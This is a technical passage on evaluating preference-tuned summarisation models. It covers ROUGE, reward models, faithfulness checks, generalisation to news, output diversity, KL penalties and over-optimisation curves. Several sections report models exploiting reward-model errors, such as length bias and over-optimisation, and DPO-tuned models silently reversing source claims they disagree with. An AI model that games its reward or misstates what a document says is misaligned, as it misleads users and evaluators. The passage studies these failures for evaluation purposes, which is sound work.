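ROUGE can also mislead when used to compare whole models. On Reddit posts, the feedback models scored slightly lower than the SFT models at temperature 0, although raters strongly preferred the feedback models. At higher temperatures the feedback models scored higher, so an evaluator using ROUGE could report either a gain or a loss from preference tuning, depending on the temperature. On news articles, where the differences in quality were large, ROUGE scores and raters' judgments both favoured the feedback models over the SFT models trained on Reddit.

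A measure's published correlation with human ratings applies to the systems that researchers tested at the time. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) points out that researchers validated ROUGE on test collections from the early 2000s, in conditions quite different from those in which it was later used. A new test with 13 summarisers and 100 CNN/DailyMail articles found only a weak correlation between ROUGE scores and human ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) reports that two measures that had done best on an older collection did poorly on CNN/DailyMail systems that copy sentences from the article, and that no measure was best on every dataset.

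Even a good correlation may be uncertain. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures, describes an analysis that found wide confidence intervals around such correlations for summarisation. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that score improvements as small as those researchers commonly report may not predict which system people would prefer.

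In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 automatic measures on over 1,500 summaries from five fields, including law and science. ROUGE and BLEU, which both measure word overlap, correlated weakly or negatively with human judgments. Language-model judges and measures built for specific aspects of summary quality did better, particularly on writing quality. The team focused on scoring without references, so the result may apply less to ROUGE when good references are available.

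### Using a reward model as the score

A reward model needs no reference summary, and it can detect errors that word overlap misses. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in the landlord example, their larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. Although trained only on Reddit posts, it agreed with raters on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

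The reward model's main weakness was a bias towards longer summaries. The team had people improve summaries with small edits, then compared the reward model's scores for the two versions with other people's preferences. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the edit made it longer, both figures were about 89%. If later training makes a model more concise, its reward score could fall even though people like the summaries better.

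The team also tested the reward models by adding "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell stories about their mistakes and don't ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger one usually scored the original higher. The smaller model may have picked this up from the many other Reddit posts that do ask for advice.

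An evaluator who uses a reward model should choose one that wasn't used to train the summariser, because optimisation tends to exploit a reward model's errors. The evaluator should also check how closely the reward model's scores match raters' judgements, separately for short and long summaries.

### Good and bad references

Raters gave the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the dataset's reference summaries. After an adjustment for length, the copied sentences still scored 5.68. Beating these references is therefore weak evidence that a model summarises well.

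Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). They compared human summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers ranked all six summaries without knowing where they came from. The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of their comparisons with the models.

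On a scale from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those by GPT and Claude on informativeness and faithfulness. The models' summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

The two results are compatible because the references and sources are so different. Liu and colleagues used human summaries from outside CNN/DailyMail, including editors' synopses of Chinese novels, news articles about scientific papers, and official summaries of European Union laws. CNN/DailyMail references are often written as if the reader has seen the headline. The first three sentences of a news article can also cover its main points, unlike those of a novel.

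The length of the source text matters even within one dataset. When Liu and colleagues used language models as judges on the science articles, human-written summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the articles and by 0.54 for the longest. We can therefore infer little about summaries of long reports from Stiennon and colleagues' success with short Reddit posts.

Models might have seen the published references during training, so Liu and colleagues also had 81 people write 120 new summaries. The writers had up to two hours for each summary and could not use AI tools. On all five datasets, the new summaries beat the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness by more than the original references did. This is fairly strong evidence that careful people still wrote better summaries than these models, although 24 new summaries per dataset is a small sample.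 We can't tell from this experiment whether preference tuning helped or hurt, because it did not test the models as they were before tuning.

Before computing win rates against reference summaries, an evaluator should have raters score some of the references blind, alongside the models' summaries. If the raters find that the references leave out key points, a fixed model's summaries make a better baseline.

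### Checking a summary against its source

Faithfulness checks compare the summary with the source, so they don't depend on a good reference summary. They differ from checks of factuality, which *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) defines as agreement with knowledge of the world. If an article gives the wrong date for an event, a faithful summary repeats that date. There are three common methods for checking faithfulness.

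- Entailment: a model trained on pairs of texts estimates the probability that the source supports a given sentence. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), which tested summaries of clinical trials, the faithfulness score is the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5.
- Question answering: a program generates questions and answers them once from the source and once from the summary. For the false landlord summary, "Who kept the deposit?" would get two different answers.
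- A language-model judge: the judge splits the summary into separate claims and decides whether the source supports each one. *HalluScan* (2026) reports the share of supported claims.

Entailment takes the least compute of these to run on a large set, but early models were trained on general data and transferred poorly to summaries. Later versions detected inconsistencies better than word overlap did. The cut-off discards information, because sentences with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. *Faithful by Design* therefore also reports the average probabilities of support and contradiction.

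The evaluator must decide whether a true claim that is missing from the source can count as supported. The *HalluScan* judge may use general knowledge as well as the source, so it could approve such a claim. Liu and colleagues found that this choice can reverse a result. When they checked claims only against the scientific papers, human-written news articles scored 0.689 and the models' summaries averaged 0.741. When they also allowed evidence from the web, the human articles scored higher. Science writers often add correct background for a general audience, and a source-only check counts this background as an error.

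The source-only rule is right for most summaries, because the reader wants to know what is in the document. The evaluator should include the same rule in the summariser's prompt. Otherwise, a model that adds helpful explanations will seem less faithful than one that explains less, even if it follows its instructions just as well.

None of these methods penalises omissions, so a summary made of one copied sentence would score perfectly if the check were accurate. If preference tuning or later training makes a model copy more, its faithfulness score can rise while its summaries become less useful. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the share of a summary's word pairs that came from the post in the same order. It was 46.0% for the larger feedback model and 48.9% for the SFT model of the same size, so copying did not explain the feedback model's gain.

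### Errors that whole-summary labels miss

Researchers usually validate faithfulness checks against human labels, one per summary. Under the standard definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people's labels follow that rule.

Five open models judged every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. Each summary then received two scores, the lowest of its sentence scores, which follows the strict rule, and their average, which allows for an occasional error. On two benchmarks, the average matched the human labels better for all five judges. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the correlation for the biggest judge was 0.47 using the average and 0.39 using the lowest score. On the other two benchmarks, the average did better for only three of the five judges.

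Errors by the judges could have produced this pattern, because one wrong verdict can change the lowest score, as with all-or-nothing rubric scores. To rule this out, the team checked 492 sentences by hand. The judges' error rates were below the minimum needed to explain the result, according to a proof in the paper.

The researchers also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but all five judges had flagged as unfaithful. These made up 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in one benchmark and between 2% and 14% in the others. An annotator reviewed the 78 sentences that every judge had flagged and found that 61 were unfaithful. The review is small, but it shows that some of the human labels are wrong under the strict rule.

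A faithfulness check can therefore score well on these benchmarks if it is as lenient as the people who labelled them. To validate a check, an evaluator should ask people to judge each sentence of a summary separately.

The same issue affects comparisons between checkpoints. In a hypothetical case, 95% of sentences are supported both before and after preference tuning, but the average summary grows from three sentences to six. If errors are independent, the share of summaries without errors falls from 86% to 74%. With 300 summaries per checkpoint, the standard error of that 12-point drop is about 3 points, so the test would detect it easily, though whole-summary labels from people might not show it.

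### Sources that contradict the model

Most faithfulness tests use harmless sources. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how models summarise documents whose claims conflict with what the models have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Both documents in a pair use the same template, but one claim fits the model's training and the other conflicts with it. A faithful summary reports the claim as written and may add a separate disclaimer.

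The table shows how much less often the models' summaries were faithful when the claim conflicted with their training.

| Model | Gap after SFT (points) | Gap after SFT and DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, DPO reduced the larger Tülu model's share of faithful summaries from 90.9% to 36.3%. After DPO, 46.9% of summaries reversed the source's claim without indicating the change, compared with 6.2% before. In those cases, someone using the model to find out what a misleading document says would get the wrong answer.

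The documents were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how models summarise ordinary news or Reddit posts. When the topic was a matter of opinion and the prompt asked only for a summary, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time. SFT contributed to the problem as well as DPO. In a controlled training run without safety data, SFT produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added 11.5. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of harmful claims are marked as the worse answers in the preference data, but this is still a hypothesis.

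An accurate entailment check should catch a reversed claim, so the evaluator doesn't need a new measure for this. The test set just has to include some documents with false or offensive claims.

### Summaries that turn neutral

A summary can be accurate and still lose the anger or worry in the original post. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) call this sentiment drift. They tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, keeping only sources with a clear positive or negative tone. A separate model then scored the sentiment of each summary.

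Their main measure is the variance of these scores across summaries. Low variance suggests that the summaries have become more alike in tone. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of sentiment in the sources with that in the summaries. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.210 | – |
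| SFT and DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| SFT and DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| SFT and DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| SFT and PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| SFT and PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| SFT and PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The paper reports a reduction of 30–40% for PPO, but in these results it ranges from 12% to 65%. At a β of 0.10, divergence from the sources also rose from 0.082 to 0.145. ROUGE-L still increased slightly in every tuned model, so an evaluator using only ROUGE would have seen an improvement.

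Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and also found the tuned model's summaries more neutral, with an average score of 2.1 against 3.4 for the SFT model's. The check is small, but it makes the drift less likely to be just an error by the sentiment model.

The proposed cause is the KL penalty, which is thought to make emotional words less probable. The researchers traced the effect of each part of the training objective on these words and concluded that the penalty caused about 82% of the suppression. But in their results, 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative. The same share for PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update, was 75%. These figures don't show how much of the total suppression came from the penalty.

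The companion paper *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the penalty's share of the total at 62%, but it also has problems. It reports a sentiment variance of 0.51 for PPO at a β of 0.10 in one place and 0.121 for standard PPO training in another, apparently on different scales. Its tests in languages other than English rely on machine translation, which may itself change the tone.

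The explanation has a more basic problem. A higher β should keep the tuned model closer to the SFT model, which had a variance of 0.210, but in the table it moves the variance further from 0.210 with both PPO and DPO. Relaxing the penalty on emotional words did raise the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, which supports the researchers' view. Even so, there is reasonable evidence that these summaries became more neutral, but not that the KL penalty was responsible.

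An evaluator can test for the drift by scoring each source and its summary with the same sentiment model and comparing the two scores. The variance of the summaries' scores is not enough on its own, because it would also fall if every summary became equally negative.

### Which measures to use

No single score covers everything that can go wrong in a summary. For a before-and-after test, a sensible set, with both checkpoints summarising the same sources, would be:

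- Preference: a win rate from human raters, or from a judge that agrees with them on both checkpoints. The opponent can be a fixed model or references that raters have found to be good.
- Faithfulness: the share of sentences that the source supports and the share of summaries with no unsupported sentence. People should check a sample of the verdicts from each checkpoint.
- Coverage: the share of a fixed list of questions about the source's main points that a reader can answer from the summary alone. A person should write or approve the questions before seeing any summaries.
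- Length and copying: the median number of words and the share of word pairs taken from the source.

Tests of tone and conflicting claims are worth adding when the intended users will summarise complaints, personal stories or disputed material. A reward-model score can help narrow many checkpoints down to the best few, as long as raters then compare those.

ROUGE and BERTScore are still useful for finding broken outputs. A sudden large drop in either score may mean that the model has started answering in the wrong language or stopping after a few words, and someone should read the summaries to find out. A change of one or two points is not evidence that the model has kept or lost its gain from preference tuning.

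## Testing on unfamiliar inputs and measuring variety

If a model tuned on Reddit posts wins most comparisons when summarising them, it may have learned to summarise or only what people like in a summary of a Reddit post. Testing it on more Reddit posts can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the evaluator has to use a kind of text that wasn't used in its tuning.

### Setting up the test

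Developers tune the model on one kind of input. The evaluator then tests it on new inputs of that kind and on inputs of another kind. The evaluator also runs both tests on the original model to show which weaknesses existed before tuning.

The unfamiliar inputs should not be used to choose the final model. Kirk and colleagues tried several learning rates and always picked the run that scored best on familiar inputs, because developers rarely have the inputs that users will send later. If news articles are the unfamiliar inputs and a team picks the run that scores best on them, it has in a small way trained on news, and its news score will be too high.

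The test on familiar kinds of input also needs new prompts. Kirk and colleagues evaluated the models released with AlpacaFarm, so they used the original procedure to generate new instructions that nobody could have used to train or choose those models. Exposure during pretraining is harder to rule out because few developers publish their pretraining data. Karouzos and colleagues included OLMo-3-7B in their study because its pretraining data are public.

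An evaluator without a second dataset can split the first one. In a side experiment with smaller models, Kirk and colleagues split the Reddit data in three ways. They tuned on short posts and tested on posts longer than the median of 245 words, tuned on a relationships forum and tested on other forums, or tuned on the more negative posts and tested on the more positive ones. For the SFT models, the gap was negligible except when the data was split by length. A small gap may therefore mean that the two sets do not differ in ways that matter for the task.

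### RLHF and SFT under different shifts

Kirk and colleagues' paper (2023) was the first systematic study of how the stages of RLHF affect performance on unfamiliar inputs in both summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, they tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit summaries and tested it on CNN/DailyMail. For instruction following, they tested the AlpacaFarm models, built on the same LLaMA model, on two unfamiliar sets, the AlpacaEval instructions and a new set of multi-step instructions. One of the multi-step instructions is to sort five emotions into two categories and explain each choice. GPT-4 compared every output with a reference answer.

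The RLHF model beat the SFT model on all five test sets, but its generalisation gap was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions. On news and AlpacaEval, the two models' gaps were about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs become less familiar, which would help explain why tuned chatbots handle such varied requests, but only the multi-step set supports this. News articles are also very different from Reddit posts, and RLHF's advantage did not grow there.

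When GPT-4 compared the RLHF and SFT answers directly, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. The win rates against reference answers did not show this change. It could be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 2 points if both sets had about 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval. Direct comparison is still useful because it measures each model against the same baseline, the other model, on every kind of input.

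Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling to separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. In this method, the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. If the reward model had failed on news, performance would have dropped more from Reddit to news with best-of-16 than with plain SFT, but the drop was the same. The reward model's agreement with human choices fell only from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news, and people also agree with each other less on the news summaries. The SFT model's weaker news summaries therefore explain most of the drop. An evaluator can use this test to decide which part of a system to improve.

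A small human check didn't confirm RLHF's advantage on news. People compared 25 summaries from each model with the references. On news, they gave both models a win rate of 30%, whereas GPT-4 gave RLHF 24% and SFT 8%. On Reddit, people gave RLHF 48% and SFT 40%, while GPT-4 gave both 40%. The difference between two human win rates has a standard error of around 10 points, so the check is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong. The evidence that RLHF helps on unfamiliar text comes mainly from GPT-4's judgments.

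### What the generalisation gap leaves out

Karouzos and colleagues compared five ways of tuning on preferences. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested three methods:

- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable
- ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one stage and needs no reference model

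They applied these to Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which were tuned on Reddit summaries and tested on news. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against the stored one. The table shows Llama's win rates before any fine-tuning and after SFT followed by DPO or GRPO.

| Model | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – | – |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 44.90 | 42.13 |
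| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 17.60 | 42.82 |

On these numbers, the DPO model is the better choice for summarising both news and Reddit posts. It did much better than the GRPO model on Reddit, and their news scores differ by only 0.7 points, a difference that would take about 80,000 comparisons per model to detect reliably. The paper describes DPO as over-specialised to Reddit and credits GRPO with preventing over-specialisation. GRPO does have a much smaller gap between its Reddit and news scores, but DPO's gap is larger because it did much better on Reddit.

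Most of DPO's gap was already there before tuning. Tuning changes the gap by the gain on Reddit minus the gain on news, which is 2.77 points for DPO (44.90 − 42.13) and −25.22 points for GRPO (17.60 − 42.82). GRPO has a small gap because it improved much more on news than on Reddit, where it added only 3 points to the SFT model's score.

The gap also depends on how hard each set of references is to beat. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

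log-odds of a win = strength of the model − strength of the reference

When two models are compared against the same reference summaries, the strength of the references cancels out of the difference between the models' log-odds of winning. It doesn't cancel when one model's results on Reddit and news are compared, because the two datasets have different references. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on Reddit and writes equally good news summaries, but the news references are stronger by 0.6 in log-odds. Its win rate on news will be 45%, and the 15-point drop will be due entirely to the stronger references.

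On the same scale, DPO would win about 84% of direct comparisons with GRPO on Reddit and 49% on news. These are predictions from the win rates, and an evaluator would do better to run the direct comparison. Each measure suits a different decision:

- To choose a model for news, compare the candidates' news scores, or compare their summaries directly.
- To find out whether tuning helped on news, subtract the untuned or SFT model's news score from the tuned model's.
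- To find out whether tuning helped more on Reddit than on news, compare the two gains.

The gap is only the change in win rate between two tests with different opponents, so it is useful mainly as a warning to look for the cause.

Differences between the references can't explain all of Llama's gap. The same judge compared OLMo's summaries with the same references, and OLMo's gap before tuning was only 2.64 points (41.78% on Reddit and 39.14% on news). Untuned Llama was evidently particularly bad at news summaries. Preference tuning did favour Reddit on OLMo. SFT on both kinds of text followed by DPO on Reddit preferences raised the Reddit score by 46.0 points and the news score by 27.8. The news summaries still improved a great deal, so "over-specialised" is misleading even for OLMo.

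SFT on text from the target domain can work about as well as preference tuning on text from another domain. Llama trained to imitate both Reddit and news summaries, with no preference tuning, had a 57.31% win rate on news, within one percentage point of the DPO model, which was trained only on Reddit data. An evaluator who reports that preferences learned on Reddit transfer to news should include this simpler alternative in the comparison.

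The ranking of the tuning methods is less certain than the effect of the data. Karouzos and colleagues report two different values for DPO's learning rate and two for PPO's KL coefficient, and a method can seem to generalise badly because of its settings. They also used only one test on news, so GRPO's small gap may not carry over to other kinds of text.

### Failures the judge missed

The team's second test suggested that some shifts hardly matter. They tuned models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on a cooking forum. The win rates on the two forums stayed within about 8 points of each other, and untuned Llama did better on cooking (61.4%) than on engineering (54.6%).

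However, the answers themselves were odd. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model tuned on engineering answers explained how fat runs off a bare pan, creates smoke and can start a fire. The judge was prompted only to pick the more helpful answer, so this style did little to hurt the model's results.

Karouzos and colleagues then wrote a second prompt that told the judge to act as a culinary expert and mark down engineering jargon. With this prompt, the score of the DPO model trained on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the score of a DPO model trained on cooking answers written by a larger model rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The small gap in the first test was therefore partly due to the first prompt. But the second prompt assumes that people on a cooking forum want a professional culinary voice, and the human raters had been asked only about helpfulness.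 Asking a few cooks to rate the same answers would show whether the engineering style bothers them.

The judge also missed a more obvious fault in news summaries. To adapt models to news without collecting human preferences, the team had Llama-3.3-70B summarise news articles, then treated its summaries as the preferred answers and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. After SFT and DPO on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B won 78.5% of its news comparisons, versus 58.1% with Reddit preferences.

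About 10% of the new summaries followed one template. They began with "The article discusses", continued with what the author argued or described, and ended with what the article recommended. The larger model that had supplied the training data used the template at a similar rate (10.5%), but it appeared in only about 0.2% of the human references and of the summaries from the model tuned on Reddit. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football rules all followed it. Each summary was fluent, and the judge saw only one at a time, so it could not detect the repetition.

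The 78.5% win rate has two other problems. News is no longer unfamiliar to this model, so the score doesn't measure how well preferences transfer from Reddit. The training also taught the model to avoid writing like the human summaries it is compared with in the test. Fang and colleagues found that judges rarely choose human summaries, especially when the two texts share few words, so part of the gain may come from the judge's preference against human summaries.

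The data helped beyond transferring the larger model's style. When the team had the same larger model write Reddit summaries instead, DPO reached only 62.9% on news. The remaining 15.6 points come from training on news. An evaluator can accept that the adaptation worked and still want human ratings of the result.

Reading 50 summaries in a row would have revealed the template. A program can also count the most common opening phrases in a model's outputs and in the references. Both checks take minutes and don't need a judge.

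### Measuring variety

The template is one kind of lost variety, and a model can lose another kind without it. Kirk and colleagues define two quantities, where D is any score for how much a set of texts differ from each other:

per-input diversity = average over prompts of D(several answers to one prompt)

across-input diversity = D(one answer to each of many prompts)

If a model summarises a given post the same way every time but writes a different summary for each post, its per-input diversity is zero, while its across-input diversity may be high. This model would suit a news service but frustrate a writer who wants several drafts. A model that fits every article into one template can vary its wording each time and still have low across-input diversity, which may make a page of its summaries tedious to read.

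Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and used three versions of D:

- Phrasing: the number of distinct words and short phrases in the set, divided by the number expected from random draws, which stops longer texts from scoring lower.
- Meaning: 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of each pair of texts. Sixteen texts make 120 pairs.
- Logic: a classifier compares sentences from different texts. Contradictions raise the score, and sentences that imply each other lower it.

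One measure of variety can rise while another falls, so an evaluator should report at least the scores for phrasing and meaning. More variety isn't always better. When summaries of the same article contradict each other, at least one is usually wrong.

Another measure, the Vendi score, is easier to interpret because it estimates the effective number of different answers in a set. If 16 answers fall into two equal groups, with identical answers within each group and no similarity between the groups, the score is 2. If the groups instead contain 12 and 4 answers, the score is about 1.8.

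Sampling settings need as much care when measuring variety as when testing quality. Karouzos and colleagues measured win rates at a temperature of 0.7 but variety at 1.0, so the variety they report is not quite that of the summaries they judged. Longer answers also affect some measures. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety between the instruction-following models, but they suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work well on long answers whose lengths differed between models.

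### How much variety tuning removes

RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same input. Kirk and colleagues trained models from the older OPT family in five sizes. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, the SFT model scored 0.79 for variety of phrasing and 0.45 for variety of meaning, while the RLHF model scored 0.07 and 0.06. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for phrasing, so the RLHF model was writing almost the same summary every time. The LLaMA models, which had a different training setup, also lost substantial variety, but less than these OPT models did.

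The loss of variety across inputs was much smaller. The LLaMA model's summaries of different posts became slightly more alike after RLHF. The largest OPT model scored 0.87 for phrasing and 0.73 for meaning both before and after RLHF. Best-of-16 sampling with LLaMA gave across-input scores similar to or higher than those of SFT, so using a reward model doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts more alike.

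Karouzos and colleagues measured per-input diversity on news, with the same numbers of prompts and samples. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B tuned only on Reddit.

| Training | News win rate | Phrasing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| SFT and PPO | 59.7 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| SFT and GRPO | 58.8 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO | 58.1 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The three preference-tuned models perform about equally well on news, but the GRPO model's summaries vary more in meaning. For a user who wants alternative summaries, this variety is a better reason to choose GRPO than its small generalisation gap.

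Some of the SFT model's variety was probably not worth keeping, because the model lost most comparisons on news, and a model that can't summarise an article can fail in many different ways. Llama trained to imitate both Reddit and news summaries won 57.3% of comparisons on news, with a meaning score of 0.31, lower than the 0.46 from Reddit data alone. Preference tuning that model with GRPO left the score almost unchanged, at 0.30.

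In a later paper, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the same team (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tried to separate useful variety from errors. They tested 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models on 15 tasks at successive stages of training. For tasks with checkable answers, they computed the meaning score twice, once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones only. On IFEval, 83.4% of the loss of variety remained among the correct answers, so most of it was a real narrowing. Less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test, so tuning had mostly removed wrong programs.

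An evaluator can adapt this to summarisation by removing summaries that fail a faithfulness check before measuring variety. If the tuned model shows a loss of variety only when unfaithful summaries are included, users have lost little of value. The check should be equally strict for both models, because any errors it misses will be measured as variety.

The OLMo study also measured what each stage removed. The table shows changes in the meaning score as percentages of the untuned model's score, averaged over all 15 tasks.

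| Version of OLMo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference tuning. The developers trained it on text from two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT, then trained on examples from more sources, which restored some variety before DPO removed it again. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all of its variety, but it was much worse at following instructions, scoring 49% on IFEval against Think's 79%.

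These results seem to conflict with the earlier studies, where the output of SFT models was varied and preference tuning narrowed it. The training data may explain the difference. In the summarisation studies, the SFT models imitated summaries by many Reddit users. When Karouzos and colleagues replaced the human summaries with those of one larger model, the meaning score after SFT was only 0.07, which left little variety for DPO to remove. This fits the view that copying a few models narrows the output, although the OLMo versions differed in more than the number of sources.

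A model's outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. On a story-writing task, the Think version's score for variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An evaluator who counted only distinct words would have reported more variety, even though the stories had become more alike in meaning.

An evaluator should therefore measure variety before SFT, after SFT and after preference tuning. Without the measurement after SFT, the whole loss of variety looks like an effect of preference tuning.

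### Whether a KL penalty preserves variety

Because the KL penalty holds the tuned model near the reference model, it ought to protect whatever variety the reference model had. In theory it does, but the protection is weak at common settings. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works through a case with two possible answers. If a share p of people prefer answer A, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has

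odds of writing A = odds under the reference model × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the reference model writes A and B equally often. With β at 1, the tuned model writes A 60% of the time, matching people's preferences. With β at 0.5, it writes A 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, the value Karouzos and colleagues used for DPO, it writes A 98% of the time, so a mild preference for A almost eliminates B.

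The KL distance is a poor indicator of this narrowing. In the last case, K is only about 0.6, which lowers the model's reward by 0.06 points. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) makes the general point that a model can stay close to the reference model by this measure and still concentrate on a few high-reward answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward. If so, a KL penalty counteracts the narrowing without removing its cause.

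A larger β should still preserve more variety than a smaller one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports this for planning tasks. Variety kept falling during training when there was no penalty. Adding one made the model less accurate on the training tasks, but preserved some of its variety if it was reasonably capable to begin with.

In the only direct test on summaries, Kirk and colleagues tuned LLaMA with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and found the reverse. Higher values reduced per-input diversity and generally lowered the win rate too. As with Krasitskii and colleagues' results for emotional tone, the theory can't explain this, because a very large β should leave the model almost identical to the more varied SFT model. Something else in the training, such as a learning rate that didn't suit the heavier penalty, may have narrowed the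 output, but Kirk and colleagues did not identify the cause.

Karouzos and colleagues never varied the strength of the penalty, and the methods they compared differ in too many other ways for the results to show what it did. They suggest that it helped reinforcement learning preserve variety. With data written by a larger model, PPO and GRPO did keep more variety than DPO (0.22 and 0.25 against 0.07). With Reddit preferences, however, PPO had the lowest meaning score of all five methods despite its penalty, at 0.21, while KTO had the highest, at 0.41.

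The OLMo study has the same limitation. Its reinforcement-learning stage used no KL penalty, and variety rose slightly in the Think version but fell slightly in Instruct. RL-Zero's 93% shows that a model can keep most of its variety without a penalty. But RL-Zero also skipped SFT and DPO, and the study included no matching run with a penalty.

For summaries, nobody has shown that raising the penalty protects variety, and the one experiment that tried it found that variety fell. A high β or a small K is therefore not evidence that a model still produces meaningfully different summaries. To test a particular setting, developers can train the model at three or more values of β, choosing a suitable learning rate for each. The evaluator can then compare these models and the SFT model on win rate and per-input diversity, all at the same temperature. If variety falls as β rises, the training runs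 need checking before anyone draws a conclusion about the penalty.

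## Tracking quality as optimisation continues

Evaluators can detect over-optimisation only if they measure quality at several levels of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to tune a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model. They varied the penalty β so that some models stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it. Raters then compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries.

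Raters' preference for the summaries rose with light tuning, then fell with further tuning even as the reward model predicted more gains. The team published summaries from a model tuned as far as K = 250. They were long and had many quirks, but still gave the rough gist of each post.

Optimising for ROUGE also improved summaries only up to a point. The team used best-of-n sampling, in which a larger n means more optimisation. Summaries selected using ROUGE peaked in quality at a smaller n than those selected using a reward model, and their peak quality was much lower. ROUGE agrees poorly with raters, so there was less to gain from optimising it.

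### Plotting the curve

An evaluator can draw this curve for any tuning run by saving checkpoints and plotting their quality against K. To estimate K, the evaluator samples answers from the checkpoint at temperature 1 and averages ln(p/q) over them, where p and q are an answer's probabilities under the checkpoint and the reference model. Longer answers tend to give a larger K, so any length limit should be the same for every checkpoint.

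The vertical axis shows the win rate on prompts held out of training, as judged by people or by a judge that agrees with them. It helps to add a second line for the win rate the reward model predicts, which is the average Bradley–Terry probability over the same pairs. If the predicted win rate keeps rising and the measured one doesn't, the model is probably over-optimised.

Neither β nor the number of training steps can replace K on the horizontal axis. In the summarisation project, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised K from 3.8 to 19.

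### The shape of the curve

Having human raters judge a model at many points during optimisation is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to instructions and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

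With x for the square root of K, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score over the reference model:

best-of-n: gain = x(a − bx)

reinforcement learning: gain = x(a − b log x)

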